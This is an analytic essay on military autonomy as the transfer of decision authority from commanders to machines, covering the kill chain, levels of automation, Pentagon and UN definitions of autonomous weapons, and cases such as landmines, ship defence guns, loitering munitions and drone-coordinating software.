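# Autonomy as the Transfer of Decision Authority from Humans to Machines in Military Decision-Making

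## Military decisions and the authority to make them

In military affairs, "autonomy" can mean that a machine makes a decision that a human used to make, for a stated task and within stated limits. The decision may be as small as which stretch of road a drone films next or as serious as whether to fire a missile. Understanding this transfer requires knowing who in an armed force has the right to make each decision and who answers for the result. A single strike involves at least six such decisions, and different people usually make them.

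### Command, control, authority and responsibility

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), the country's basic text on the subject, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates because of rank or assignment. It adds that only an individual can hold command, not an institution or a group. *The Officer at Work* (Swain and Pierce, 2017) shows that the American definition is almost word for word the same.

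Control is narrower than command and means authority over part of what other units do. In practice, staff make sure orders take effect by sending out plans, comparing them with the reports that come back, and adjusting. The Australian text calls command an art and control more of a science, because control deals with measurable things such as rates of movement and the effects of weapons. Most Western doctrine mentions the two together, as command and control (C2). *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) adopts the US definition, under which C2 is a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The term also covers the people, rules and networks that make this possible.

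Authority is the right and power to judge, act or command. Decision authority is the recognised right to settle a particular question, such as whether to strike a building. Responsibility is the duty to do something to an accepted standard, and accountability means answering for the result. Swain and Pierce argue that these ideas depend on one another. It makes little sense to hold people responsible for something they had no power to do.

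Commanders of thousands cannot make every decision, so they delegate authority to subordinates, who become responsible for how they use it. The commanders still keep full responsibility for the whole force. Australian doctrine applies this principle strictly, holding commanders responsible for what happens under their command regardless of their personal knowledge or fault. It gives the example of a 2017 American raid in Yemen, after which the head of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, publicly accepted responsibility for the death of a serviceman, the loss of an aircraft and between four and twelve civilian casualties.

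A commander can be accountable for a strike without being guilty of a crime. Under Australian law, a commander who fails to control subordinates properly is criminally liable for their war crimes only if the commander knew of the crimes, or was reckless about them, and did not take reasonable measures to prevent, repress or report them.

Policy determines who has the authority to decide, and it can change during a war. In the war against the Islamic State, the head of Central Command at first had to decide how much risk to civilians a strike could carry. The coalition later let the task force commander or a deputy make that decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. Authority can move lower still when the need is urgent. Huntley (2022) advised American strike teams for a decade as a Navy lawyer and draws on that experience in *Airstrikes, Civilian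 Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*. He explains that when troops must defend themselves, the most senior person on the ground may call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. If a strike is expected to harm civilians, the decision can instead move up the chain of command.

Some writers readily apply this scheme to machines. The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, an opinion column, argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command and all of the responsibility. When a colonel delegates to a captain, however, both can answer for the outcome. Delegating to a machine adds no one who can answer for it, because a court can punish a fallible commander but not a fallible robot, as *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out.

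### The kill chain

American doctrine divides a strike on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting by joint forces, lists the inputs and required outputs of each step.

Finding means detecting something that may matter. No force can watch everywhere, so staff first decide where to look, marking out areas of interest and pointing drones, radars or patrols at them. Once they detect something, they may pursue it at once, hand it to slower planning, keep watching, or drop it. Fixing means positively identifying the target, locating it precisely enough for an attack, and estimating how long it will stay exposed. Tracking means keeping sensors on it. If the sensors lose the target, staff probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

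Most of the formal deciding happens in the fourth step, which is confusingly called "target". Staff first check that the object is a valid target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Target Development* quotes the rule that the object's function must bear on the commander's objectives and that the object must meet the requirements of the law of war. The staff also check the rules of engagement, a force's own limits on when it may shoot. Then they choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and nearby buildings, make sure that friendly forces are clear, and present an option to whoever can approve it.

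A strike on a lawful target can still be unlawful. *Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2015) separates five elements on which legality depends: the target, the weapon, the execution of the attack, the incidental damage and the location. A bomb may be too large for a street where a smaller one would have been acceptable. An attack is also unlawful if the civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects, and there is no formula for converting one into the other.

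Engaging means passing the order to a unit that understands it and carries it out. The people involved must keep checking what the object is and watching for changes that would alter the decision, so stopping is itself a decision. Assessment then determines whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it.

*JP 3-60* describes finding, fixing, tracking and assessing as heavy on intelligence work, and the "target" and "engage" steps as heavy on decision-making. Formal decisions do follow that division, but an analyst who identifies an object also does much to determine whether anyone will fire at it. A single aircraft with its own sensors and weapons can carry out all the steps, with a much shorter approval process.

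### A launcher near a village

In an invented example, a patrol tells its brigade headquarters, which directs a few thousand soldiers, that a truck-mounted missile launcher is under trees 300 metres from a village. No software ranks or recommends anything. The brigade is American, and its division of labour follows the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), except that the lawyer's part is based on Huntley's account.

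Much of the deciding took place before the patrol called. The brigade commander has approved a list of "high-payoff" targets, whose loss would do most for her plan, and launchers are on it. She has also approved the standards that a report must meet, guidance on how to attack each kind of target, and a plan for where sensors look. What remains is this:

| Decision | Who does the groundwork | Who settles it |
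|---|---|---|
| Where to look | The collection manager matches drones, radars and patrols to areas | The operations officer directs the search within the commander's plan |
| What the object is | Intelligence analysts weigh the report and ask for a second source | The field artillery intelligence officer judges whether it meets the standards |
| Whether it is a lawful target | The military lawyer tests the evidence and advises | The commander |
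| Which weapon to use | Fire support and targeting officers compare options and estimate damage | The commander approves; the operations officer assigns a unit |
| Whether to fire | The staff recommend | The commander, her delegate, or a higher commander if the expected civilian harm requires it |
| When to stop | The observer and the firing unit watch for changes | Whoever controls the engagement; the commander decides on any second strike |

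The launcher is probably only a "suspected target" if the patrol's report is the only evidence, and someone must confirm it before anybody attacks. To count as a target, it needs a location accurate enough for the weapon and a recent enough report. For an enemy artillery battery, the manual's example allows an error of up to 150 metres for cannon and up to a kilometre for attack aircraft, presumably because the aircrew can look for the battery themselves. How long a report stays valid depends on "dwell time", the period for which doctrine expects that type of target to stay in place. After that, the staff must verify the report again.

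The lawyer has no veto. Huntley writes that his contribution was often to ask questions, such as how old the information was and what connected the object to the enemy. The damage estimate matters because of the village, but the method is known to leave out civilians who happen to pass through and secondary explosions, which a loaded missile launcher is likely to cause.

*Understanding the Shift in Responsibility of Fires at Echelon*, by Zikowitz, Sloss and Crain, describes how the US Army is moving artillery, drones and intelligence staff from its brigades to the division, the next formation up. They estimate that a brigade with only its own mortars can shape the fight no more than five kilometres beyond its front line. If the division lends the brigade an artillery battalion, the brigade can keep the decision to fire. Without the loan, it would have to ask the division to strike, and the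 division would decide whether to fire.

### Boyd's loop and the value of speed

An armed force cares how long this process takes, most plainly because the launcher may drive away at any moment. A more general reason comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and colonel who set out to explain how people make decisions in air combat. He described a loop of four steps. A pilot observes, taking in information; orients himself, working out what it means in the light of his training, experience and culture; decides on a course of action; and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop begins again.

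According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Boyd claimed that success comes from completing this loop faster than the opponent, ideally until the opponent's loop collapses. If one side acts while the other is still deciding, the slower side's decision fits a situation that no longer exists, so it has to observe again and falls further behind. The theory began with dogfights, but Simonetti and Tripodi note that the US Marine Corps' manual on command and control uses the loop to describe the basic sequence of the whole command and control process.

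Armies have long sped up decisions by delegating them to subordinates. In the nineteenth century Prussian armies grew too spread out for one commander to direct in detail, and Helmuth von Moltke, who led the general staff, preferred broad directives to detailed orders. This is the root of mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and limits and leaving the method to them. Boyd admired the German version because it saved time, since a lieutenant who already knew the aim did not have to ask for instructions.

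Orientation, rather than speed alone, was the centre of Boyd's scheme, and he would have seen no value in a headquarters that sees and shoots quickly but misreads what it sees. The record of American airstrikes gives some support to the concern that haste leads to such misreadings. According to Huntley, reviews of civilian deaths found that mistakes were more likely in strikes that staff put together within minutes or hours, or in self-defence, than in those they had planned over weeks. Haste is not the only difference, though, because planned strikes tend to be against obvious military objects such as bases, while quick ones often involve people and vehicles that are hard to identify.

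### Advice, weapons and the human's place in the loop

Machines can enter this process as advisers or as weapons. A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or drafts options for a human who formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates military use of such systems to the 1970s and places them mainly in Boyd's first three steps. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. The two differ in whether the output goes to a person or directly into an attack. In the brigade's case, a decision-support system might rank the launcher third in a list on somebody's screen, while an autonomous weapon might circle over the trees and dive on whatever matches its description of a launcher.

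How the machine produces its output also matters. Fixed-rule automation follows conditions that a person wrote, such as "raise an alert if a vehicle longer than ten metres stops inside this area". Anyone with access can read the rule, but it fails in cases its author did not foresee. In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, often labelled images, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit them. Because nobody wrote the criteria, it is harder to tell why the program might mistake a timber lorry for a launcher. It may also do badly on terrain unlike that in its examples. Large language models are machine-learning programs that produce text. They can condense forty patrol reports into a paragraph or draft an order, but they can also write false sentences that read fluently.

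One product may contain all of these. According to the American software company Palantir, its product MetaConstellation combines image recognition, alerts that users define by rule, and a feature for asking questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should stop arguing about military "AI" in general, because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. They are right, because in the brigade example an error in a drafted summary and an error in a weapon's target recognition would affect the village through very different chains of events.

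The usual terms for the human's role alongside such machines are *in*, *on* and *out of* the loop. A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine can take it, as when the commander must press a key before the circling weapon dives. A human on the loop can stop an action already under way, but the machine does not wait for permission, so the weapon dives unless she calls it off. A human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop the action, as when the weapon has lost its radio link and dives anyway.

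Writers use these phrases loosely. Simonetti and Tripodi expect the "decide" step to still need a human "on the loop", but they stress experience and judgement in making the decision, which sounds more like a human "in the loop". In The Cipher Brief column, putting someone "in the loop" seems to mean putting them in physical danger. The phrases also fit single decisions better than whole systems. A brigade might let software choose where its drones look without supervision but require the commander's approval for every shot. The phrases describe only a formal power, since an officer is "on the loop" with either four seconds or ten minutes to call off a missile.

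## Autonomy as the transfer of decision authority

A machine has autonomy over a decision when an organisation lets the machine's output settle a question that a person used to settle. Calling a machine autonomous conveys very little unless the description also states who transferred the decision, which decision it was, which system now makes it, how long the arrangement lasts, what limits apply, and whether anyone can take back the authority to make it.

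In the brigade's example, the commander might let the circling weapon choose which vehicle to hit. Her permission would last forty minutes, cover an area of woodland that stops short of the village, and apply only to objects that match the weapon's description of a missile launcher. She could withdraw it by radio. If the radio link failed, she could no longer do so, and the weapon would become more autonomous even though its software had not changed.

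### Delegation, decision rights and target selection

The Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reached a similar definition in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The study treats autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity, a term broad enough to cover a person or a machine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, the Board also wanted people to be able to tell whether a system in use is still "within its envelope of competence", and to act if it is not. A commander who cannot tell that a weapon is failing has no reason to call it off, so the power to take a decision back is of little use without this ability.

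Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, applies the idea to command and control through "decision rights", meaning who may make which decisions. He argues that commanders should allocate these rights to robots and software agents as explicitly as they do to officers. A machine's autonomy can then be described by the kind of decision it has received and the kind of override that exists. An override requires somebody to monitor the situation, which takes information and usually communications. Alberts also observes that planners seldom think of the software in their networks as holding decision rights. In the brigade, a program might discard every sensor report more than thirty minutes old before an analyst sees it. The program would then be deciding which evidence to exclude, perhaps without the commander knowing that anyone had delegated that decision.

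The US test for an autonomous weapon is narrower. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023) classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage" targets by itself. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, but it may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot.

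Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A weapon that the brigade sends after the launcher the patrol reported is therefore semi-autonomous, while an identical weapon sent after launchers in general is autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A weapon that can choose its target without an operator is still autonomous if she can stop it, and is then classified as "operator-supervised".

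This test is a special case of the transfer of decision authority, in which the decision is target selection and the recipient is a weapon. Sari notes in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) that most rival definitions of autonomous weapons use a similar test. A United Nations group of government experts agreed its own version on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group described a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The International Committee of the Red Cross had called the draft's characterisation "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

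Other definitions are based on qualities of the machine itself. Schraagen compares several of them in *Bounded Autonomy*. NATO's requires a system to function without outside intervention, within programmed parameters, using "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". David Kaber, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, requires an autonomous agent to sustain itself in its environment, perform without help, and set its own goals. Few if any current weapons would meet his definition, because people set their goals. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who reviewed twelve definitions, require an agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Schraagen takes this to mean a machine that learns by itself, which commanders would find too unpredictable to use. But the definition doesn't require the machine to change its own rules, and even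 an old naval gun arguably changes its internal state when it switches from searching to tracking.

Defining autonomy by capability lets an engineer test a machine without knowing who will use it, but it leaves out permission. The American arms company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole attack mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The drone can decide whether to strike, but its users have kept that decision. Capability still matters to anyone writing rules, because an army could allow the drone to strike without approval far faster than it could build a new one.

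The Pentagon's definitions mix the two approaches. They define an autonomous weapon by capability, as one that "can" select targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by purpose, as one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the extra senior review required for most autonomous weapons only if it has no mode in which its makers or users intend it to select targets itself.

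### Automation, intelligence and remote operation

Automation means that a machine does something in place of a person. A mechanism that rams shells into a gun automates hard labour but takes over no important decision. Alberts points out that autonomy needs automation, because a machine cannot exercise a decision right unless it can turn information into a result by itself. He adds that automating one decision often moves human attention to other decisions instead of removing people from the task.

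A machine's intelligence is its ability to solve difficult problems. A language model might plan an entire attack but have no authority over any part of it, because the commander must approve the plan. The Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns that defend warships, designed in the 1970s without any modern AI, do decide what to shoot at. Schraagen argues that teaching such a gun to tell friend from foe would make it more intelligent but not much more autonomous. That holds only if nobody was making the distinction before. If an officer used to switch the gun off whenever friendly aircraft came near, and now leaves this to the gun, another decision has passed from human to machine.

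Remote operation separates people from the machine physically, but they still make the decisions. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimate that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people. The crew includes a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer preparing the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

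One attack can combine all of these. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine flew small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security describes operators choosing the final target groups on their screens, while software could keep a drone on course after it lost its signal, pick out targets by camera and detonate the charge on impact. Remote operators still largely chose the targets, but machines handled much of what followed.

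### Levels of automation

Engineers have long tried to express the division of work between people and machines as a number. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978, in a study of undersea vehicles under remote control. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the version below, here in paraphrase, in 2000:

1. The computer gives no help; the human decides and acts.
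2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

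The same 2000 paper argued that one number was not enough, because a machine can help with four different functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree. The functions roughly match Boyd's four steps. Here is how several versions of the brigade's attack on the launcher might score on both schemes:

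| Version of the attack | Ten-level scale | Acquire | Analyse | Select | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, staff and gun crew, with no software that ranks or recommends | 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Software ranks the launcher third on a short list | 3 | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Circling weapon dives if the commander presses a key | 5 | High | High | Medium | High |
| Circling weapon dives unless she calls it off | 6 | High | High | High | High |
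| Circling weapon dives after losing its radio link | No clear score | High | High | High | High |

The ranking software's single score of only 3 misleadingly suggests that people still do nearly everything, when the software has taken over most of the analysis. If it has mistaken a timber lorry for a launcher, everyone who uses the list starts from that mistake. Whether they would notice depends on how far people defer to a machine's advice.

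The top of the scale has a different defect, which is that no level describes a weapon that has lost its communications link, although the loss greatly changes what the commander can do in practice. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the human learns after the machine acts. A weapon without a link cannot report to the human, as level 7 requires, and it is not ignoring the human, as at level 10, because no order can reach it.

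The number also does not reflect the stakes. A camera drone that chooses which road to film and then reports its choice scores 7, higher than a missile that waits for the commander to press a key. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) avoids this by treating the transfer of decision authority and the use of lethal force as separate dimensions. The study surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that varied in both. Support fell as more authority passed to the machine and was lower for lethal than for non-lethal uses. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

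Alberts, writing from the point of view of command, adds that the scale does not distinguish between kinds of decision, though choosing from a fixed set of options is much easier than inventing them. It also leaves out the information and communications that the machine needs, and it describes one machine working with some number of people, whereas he expects future forces to include teams made up only of machines. NASA engineers partly addressed the problem by writing a separate eight-level scale for each of Boyd's four steps when designing a crewed spacecraft. The Defense Science Board went further and recommended abandoning efforts to define levels of autonomy. Kaber also rejects levels, arguing that a machine that does not govern itself is merely automated.

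Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers or officials, still think the right question is how autonomous a weapon is. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, they define autonomy by how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. Discretion is easier to compare than a level of automation if the comparison concerns one decision. A weapon that may hit any vehicle within fifty kilometres for six hours has more discretion than one that may hit only launchers in a single wood for forty minutes.

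### Four hard cases

A landmine is about the simplest machine that can kill with no operator present. A soldier chooses where to bury it, and the fuse determines when it explodes and therefore whom it kills. A mine seems to qualify as an autonomous weapon under a literal reading of "select and engage". The Department of Defense avoids this problem by excluding mines from its directive.

Defining autonomy as a transfer of decision authority fits an anti-personnel mine only in part. A sentry guarding a path would try to find out who was coming before deciding whether to shoot. A mine on the same path takes over the shooting, but its pressure plate responds only to weight, so neither a person nor a machine any longer decides whether the person approaching is a soldier or a farmer. This transfer may last for decades, and reversing it means finding the mine and digging it up. Authority given to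 a very crude machine can therefore be harder to take back than authority given to an advanced one. The ICRC makes a related connection when it asks states to ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, which is almost exactly how the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines describes those mines.

A ship's close-in gun is meant to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before they hit. Schraagen explains that operators set minimum and maximum values for features such as speed and angle of approach. Once they switch the gun on, it searches for, tracks and fires at anything within those limits, including a friendly aircraft. While the gun is on, the captain has transferred to it the decision to fire at incoming objects in the air around the ship. The crew can take that decision back by switching the gun off, but perhaps not quickly enough to save a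 friendly aircraft.

Under the directive, the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It needs no special senior review if it defends a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks and fires only at objects, not people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the prevailing definition is broad enough to include ordinary equipment that is decades old, such as this gun. That breadth does not count against the definition, because the gun does decide what to shoot. Armed forces have been able to accept this because the limits are tight and, as Sari notes of such systems, civilians are mostly absent from the places where they operate.

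A loitering munition is a flying bomb that can circle while it waits for a target. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches an area for enemy radar signals and dives on the source. Its operators choose the area and the class of target, and the Harpy selects which radar to attack. It is autonomous by the directive's test because "enemy radars" are a general class rather than a specific group. Homing missiles behave in nearly the same way. The directive calls a missile that finds its target after launch semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only objects an operator selected will be in its seeker's view. Whether such a missile counts as autonomous can therefore depend on where and when a crew fires it.

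The dispute over whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone acted autonomously in Libya is hard to resolve. A 2021 UN report described the Libyan government's forces using it against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between the drone and its operators. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and has said that its precision strikes are entirely the work of a human operator. The answer depends on what the operators chose before contact ended, so the missing connection does not settle it. If an operator had marked a particular truck, a human selected the target, but if the operators had sent the drone towards a road with permission to hit any convoy, the drone did. Distinguishing between these cases would require mission records or the drone's settings.

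Software that assigns targets to many drones is the hardest case, because no single object both chooses and attacks. Suppose the brigade has forty drones and the commander has approved a list of twenty-five targets. A program matches drones to targets and sets the order of attack. The commander still chooses the targets, but she has transferred the choice of weapon and the timing, which previously took her approval and an operations officer's assignment. If the program may also add to the list anything its image recognition labels as a launcher, she has transferred the choice of targets too, even though each drone only flies to the coordinates it receives.

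This second arrangement is hard to classify under the directive. No drone looks autonomous by itself, because none selects a target, but the drones do not meet the definition of semi-autonomous weapons either, because no operator selected the targets. The arrangement can be classified only by treating the drones and the program together as one weapon system.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

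Bondar and Mande propose something close to that. The directive's test concerns who selects and engages the target, not what the system is made of, but they argue that in practice people apply it to the drone itself. The software that commands the drones can combine sensor reports, assign targets, and determine when and what to strike, and they expect it soon to do this without a human in the loop. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation, whether it is part of a munition or is software commanding one. Otherwise, they warn, the software that makes the lethal decision will not be subject to the testing and accountability that apply to the munition.

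The scale of drone warfare gives the proposal some urgency. Bondar and Mande report that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Ukraine uses some 400 types and hundreds of thousands of individual drones a month, and its Delta software links them. Volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map, and it now helps troops to keep drones out of one another's way, identify friendly forces, analyse live video and exchange messages. None of those functions is the same as choosing a target and attacking it. Bondar and Mande say that the coordinating software will "eventually" make autonomous decisions across the whole kill chain. They are inconsistent about present weapons, saying at one point that nobody has fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from end to end and at another that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

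Horowitz and Kahn instead separate the decision to begin an operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of a weapon against a target. Software that recommends targets belongs to the middle stage. They state that such tools "are not weapon systems", because humans decide whether to proceed and then pass the targets to whoever operates the weapons. Their argument is sound as long as humans make that decision, but it does not cover a program that sends targets straight to the drones, the case that most concerns Bondar and Mande.

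The texts could cover more networked software than the emphasis on drones suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons* interpreted an earlier version of the directive as covering far more than the platform that fires. In the UN group, earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded equipment a weapon can work without. Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which could fire without it. The adopted text refers only to weapons and components "operating together", which the chair maintained meant the same thing, though Sari doubts it. In a network where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and any of several weapons fires, the components that make up the "weapon" may change from one attack to the next. Because the text refers to what the combination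 is "capable" of, it might also include components that merely could contribute. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not usually considered a weapon.

Bondar and Mande's proposal has a similar weakness. Their formal definition requires an agent to select and engage targets, but they also include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". This broader definition would cover software that enlarges satellite photographs. It would also heavily burden the Pentagon's review process, in which three senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and review them again if the algorithms change substantially. Bondar and Mande do not explain how this process could work for command software that developers constantly revise.

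In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Tan proposed updating the directive, which the White House had ordered the Pentagon to revise, while keeping its categories. One of Tan's examples shows where those categories are unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The formation was a specific target group, but it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The directive requires designers to make weapons stop, or ask an operator, when they cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, but a tank hiding in a nearby wood could be within both limits. The commander transferred to the drones the choice among the tanks in that formation. Once the formation has scattered, her permission no longer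 identifies any targets, so the drones should have to ask unless she has said otherwise.

Tan also wants the Pentagon to state where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit, and accepts that in future the weapon may not be the main site of autonomy. That concession brings Tan fairly close to Bondar and Mande. They differ mostly over whether to write a new definition that covers decisions made in software or to keep the current one and explain how it applies.

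Either could work if the rule identified which decision the machine makes. Software that can send a target to a weapon without human involvement meets the "select and engage" test, and it would be odd to exempt it because it runs on a server. Software that only pairs weapons with targets a commander has approved makes a different decision and needs different checks.

### Whether a machine can hold authority

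Some people will object to the word "authority" because authority in an armed force comes with responsibility, and a machine cannot answer for its acts. Schraagen mentions a related complaint from a legal scholar, who opposes calling software an "agent" because agency in law is tied to liability. On this view, the captain of the ship is simply using the gun, not giving it authority, and "transfer" is a figure of speech that could help people shift the blame.

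The objection is correct about responsibility. The Pentagon's policy places the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, and no serious definition moves that duty to the weapon. But a machine can settle a question without being responsible for the result. At many professional tennis tournaments, an electronic system now calls the ball in or out. The players accept its call and the point is over, but the organisers are responsible if the call is wrong.

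A machine's decision authority is therefore more limited than a captain's. It means only that the organisation treats the machine's output as final within the stated limits. The gun is still more than a tool like a rifle, because a rifleman chooses each target and the ship's captain does not.

Naming the person who made the transfer also makes it somewhat harder to shift blame. Jungherr and colleagues summarise a literature on "responsibility gaps", which arise when an opaque combination of people and machines causes harm and it is difficult to identify anyone to hold accountable. If a record shows that a particular commander gave a particular weapon forty minutes in a particular wood, an investigator has somewhere to start. The record does not close the gap completely, because the fault may lie with a developer or a tester.

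### The choice made earlier

Schraagen's own, deeper objection rests on "bounded autonomy", an idea he models on Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the observation that people reason with simplified pictures of a world too complex for them. Machines, similarly, act by themselves only within a simplified model that people have supplied. Long before a loitering munition takes off, people have programmed the features of its targets, tested it, planned the mission and set its constraints. Schraagen calls this work "mission autonomy" and regards it as the job of humans. The weapon is left with "platform autonomy", which depends heavily on what people have already fixed. The Defense Science Board similarly stressed in 2012 that humans supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Defense Science Boards Urges Greater Autonomy for Military Unmanned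 Systems* (2012).

Schraagen therefore distinguishes two meanings of "target selection": picking a target after launch, and specifying in software what a target is. Humans always do the second. On this view, a guided missile aimed at one radar and a Harpy programmed to attack radars in general differ in degree, and both are under human control. He compares looking only at what happens after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the whole hospital's way of working produced.

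Some decision authority has still moved to the machine, though he is right that the earlier work matters and that an inquiry into a bad strike should not stop at the weapon. Adopting a rule is not the same as deciding every case under it. If a brigade commander tells a captain to destroy any launcher in the woods, it is the captain who decides to fire on a particular truck found there. Replacing the captain with a circling weapon does not turn the commander's earlier decision into a decision about the truck. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the UN experts' draft of December 2025, took the same position in a clause under which a system could still count as an autonomous weapon even though a human had set the parameters of its targets.

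Humans can transfer decision authority to a machine within limits. How much authority they transfer depends on how many outcomes their own choice leaves open. When an operator aims a missile at one stationary radar and the missile can hit nothing else, she has chosen the target and the missile only carries out the attack. When she launches a Harpy into an area with six radars, the Harpy selects which one to attack. Schraagen accepts that such differences exist but thinks they do not sharply divide weapons into kinds. He is probably right, which gives an army more reason to write down the area, the time and the class of target instead of relying on a label.

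The earlier human choice also controls less when the weapon relies on machine learning. Someone who sets a speed limit for a naval gun can work out which objects it will cover. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that nobody can do this reliably for a trained system in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a commander authorises a trained weapon to attack "launchers" as she understands the word. If the weapon also classifies a timber lorry under wet trees as a launcher, it may hit the lorry even though she made no choice about it.

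## When a human approves but the machine's judgement decides

A commander who must approve every strike holds decision authority over each one. But if she approves whatever her software recommends, the software's judgement determines what the brigade attacks, and no order or record shows this change. To describe her position, we need a second kind of authority, based on belief rather than rank.

### Cognitive authority

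Patrick Wilson, a librarian and philosopher at Berkeley, used the term "cognitive authority" in his book *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983). He started from the fact that people learn almost everything beyond their own narrow experience from others, and so have to judge who knows what they are talking about. *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset* (Blechinger, 2023) quotes his definition of it as "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper". Encyclopedia.pub distinguishes it from administrative authority, which comes with a position in a hierarchy.

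A source has cognitive authority only for people who regard it as an expert, whether or not it is one. This authority comes in degrees and covers a limited range of questions. A commander may rely heavily on an analyst about vehicles and hardly at all about the weather.

People grant this authority for several reasons, including a source's occupation, training and reputation, and the plausibility of what it tells them. The most important reason for machines is what Wilson called the performance rule, that anyone who achieves striking results must have the knowledge needed to achieve them. Software that has found six launchers in a week gains authority this way, even if nobody in the brigade knows how it found them. But six successes on open roads are weak evidence that the software is right about a launcher under wet trees.

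Wilson was writing about people, but his idea extends fairly easily to software. *Patrick Wilson* (White, 2019) describes a 1973 paper in which Wilson imagined a system that would give people answers suited to their concerns. He compared it to military intelligence and warned that it could mislead its users, as any tutor can.

The word "consciously" is harder to apply. An analyst who trusts a ranking knows that she trusts it. If a program discards a report before she sees it, the program affects what she thinks, but she cannot accept that influence as proper if she does not know about it. Hidden filtering is therefore influence without cognitive authority, unless the people who rely on the program know about the filter and accept its judgement in place of their own.

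### When deferring is rational

Deferring to a machine is sometimes sensible. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person normally has good grounds to accept an authority if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following it than by working the matter out for herself. Raz was mainly concerned with authorities that issue directives, such as governments, but this test works for advisers too.

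The relevant reasons are those that apply to the decider, whether or not she has them in mind. The brigade commander has reason to destroy the launcher and also to spare the village. Software that is better than her staff at detecting launchers but worse at detecting farmers could therefore fail the test.

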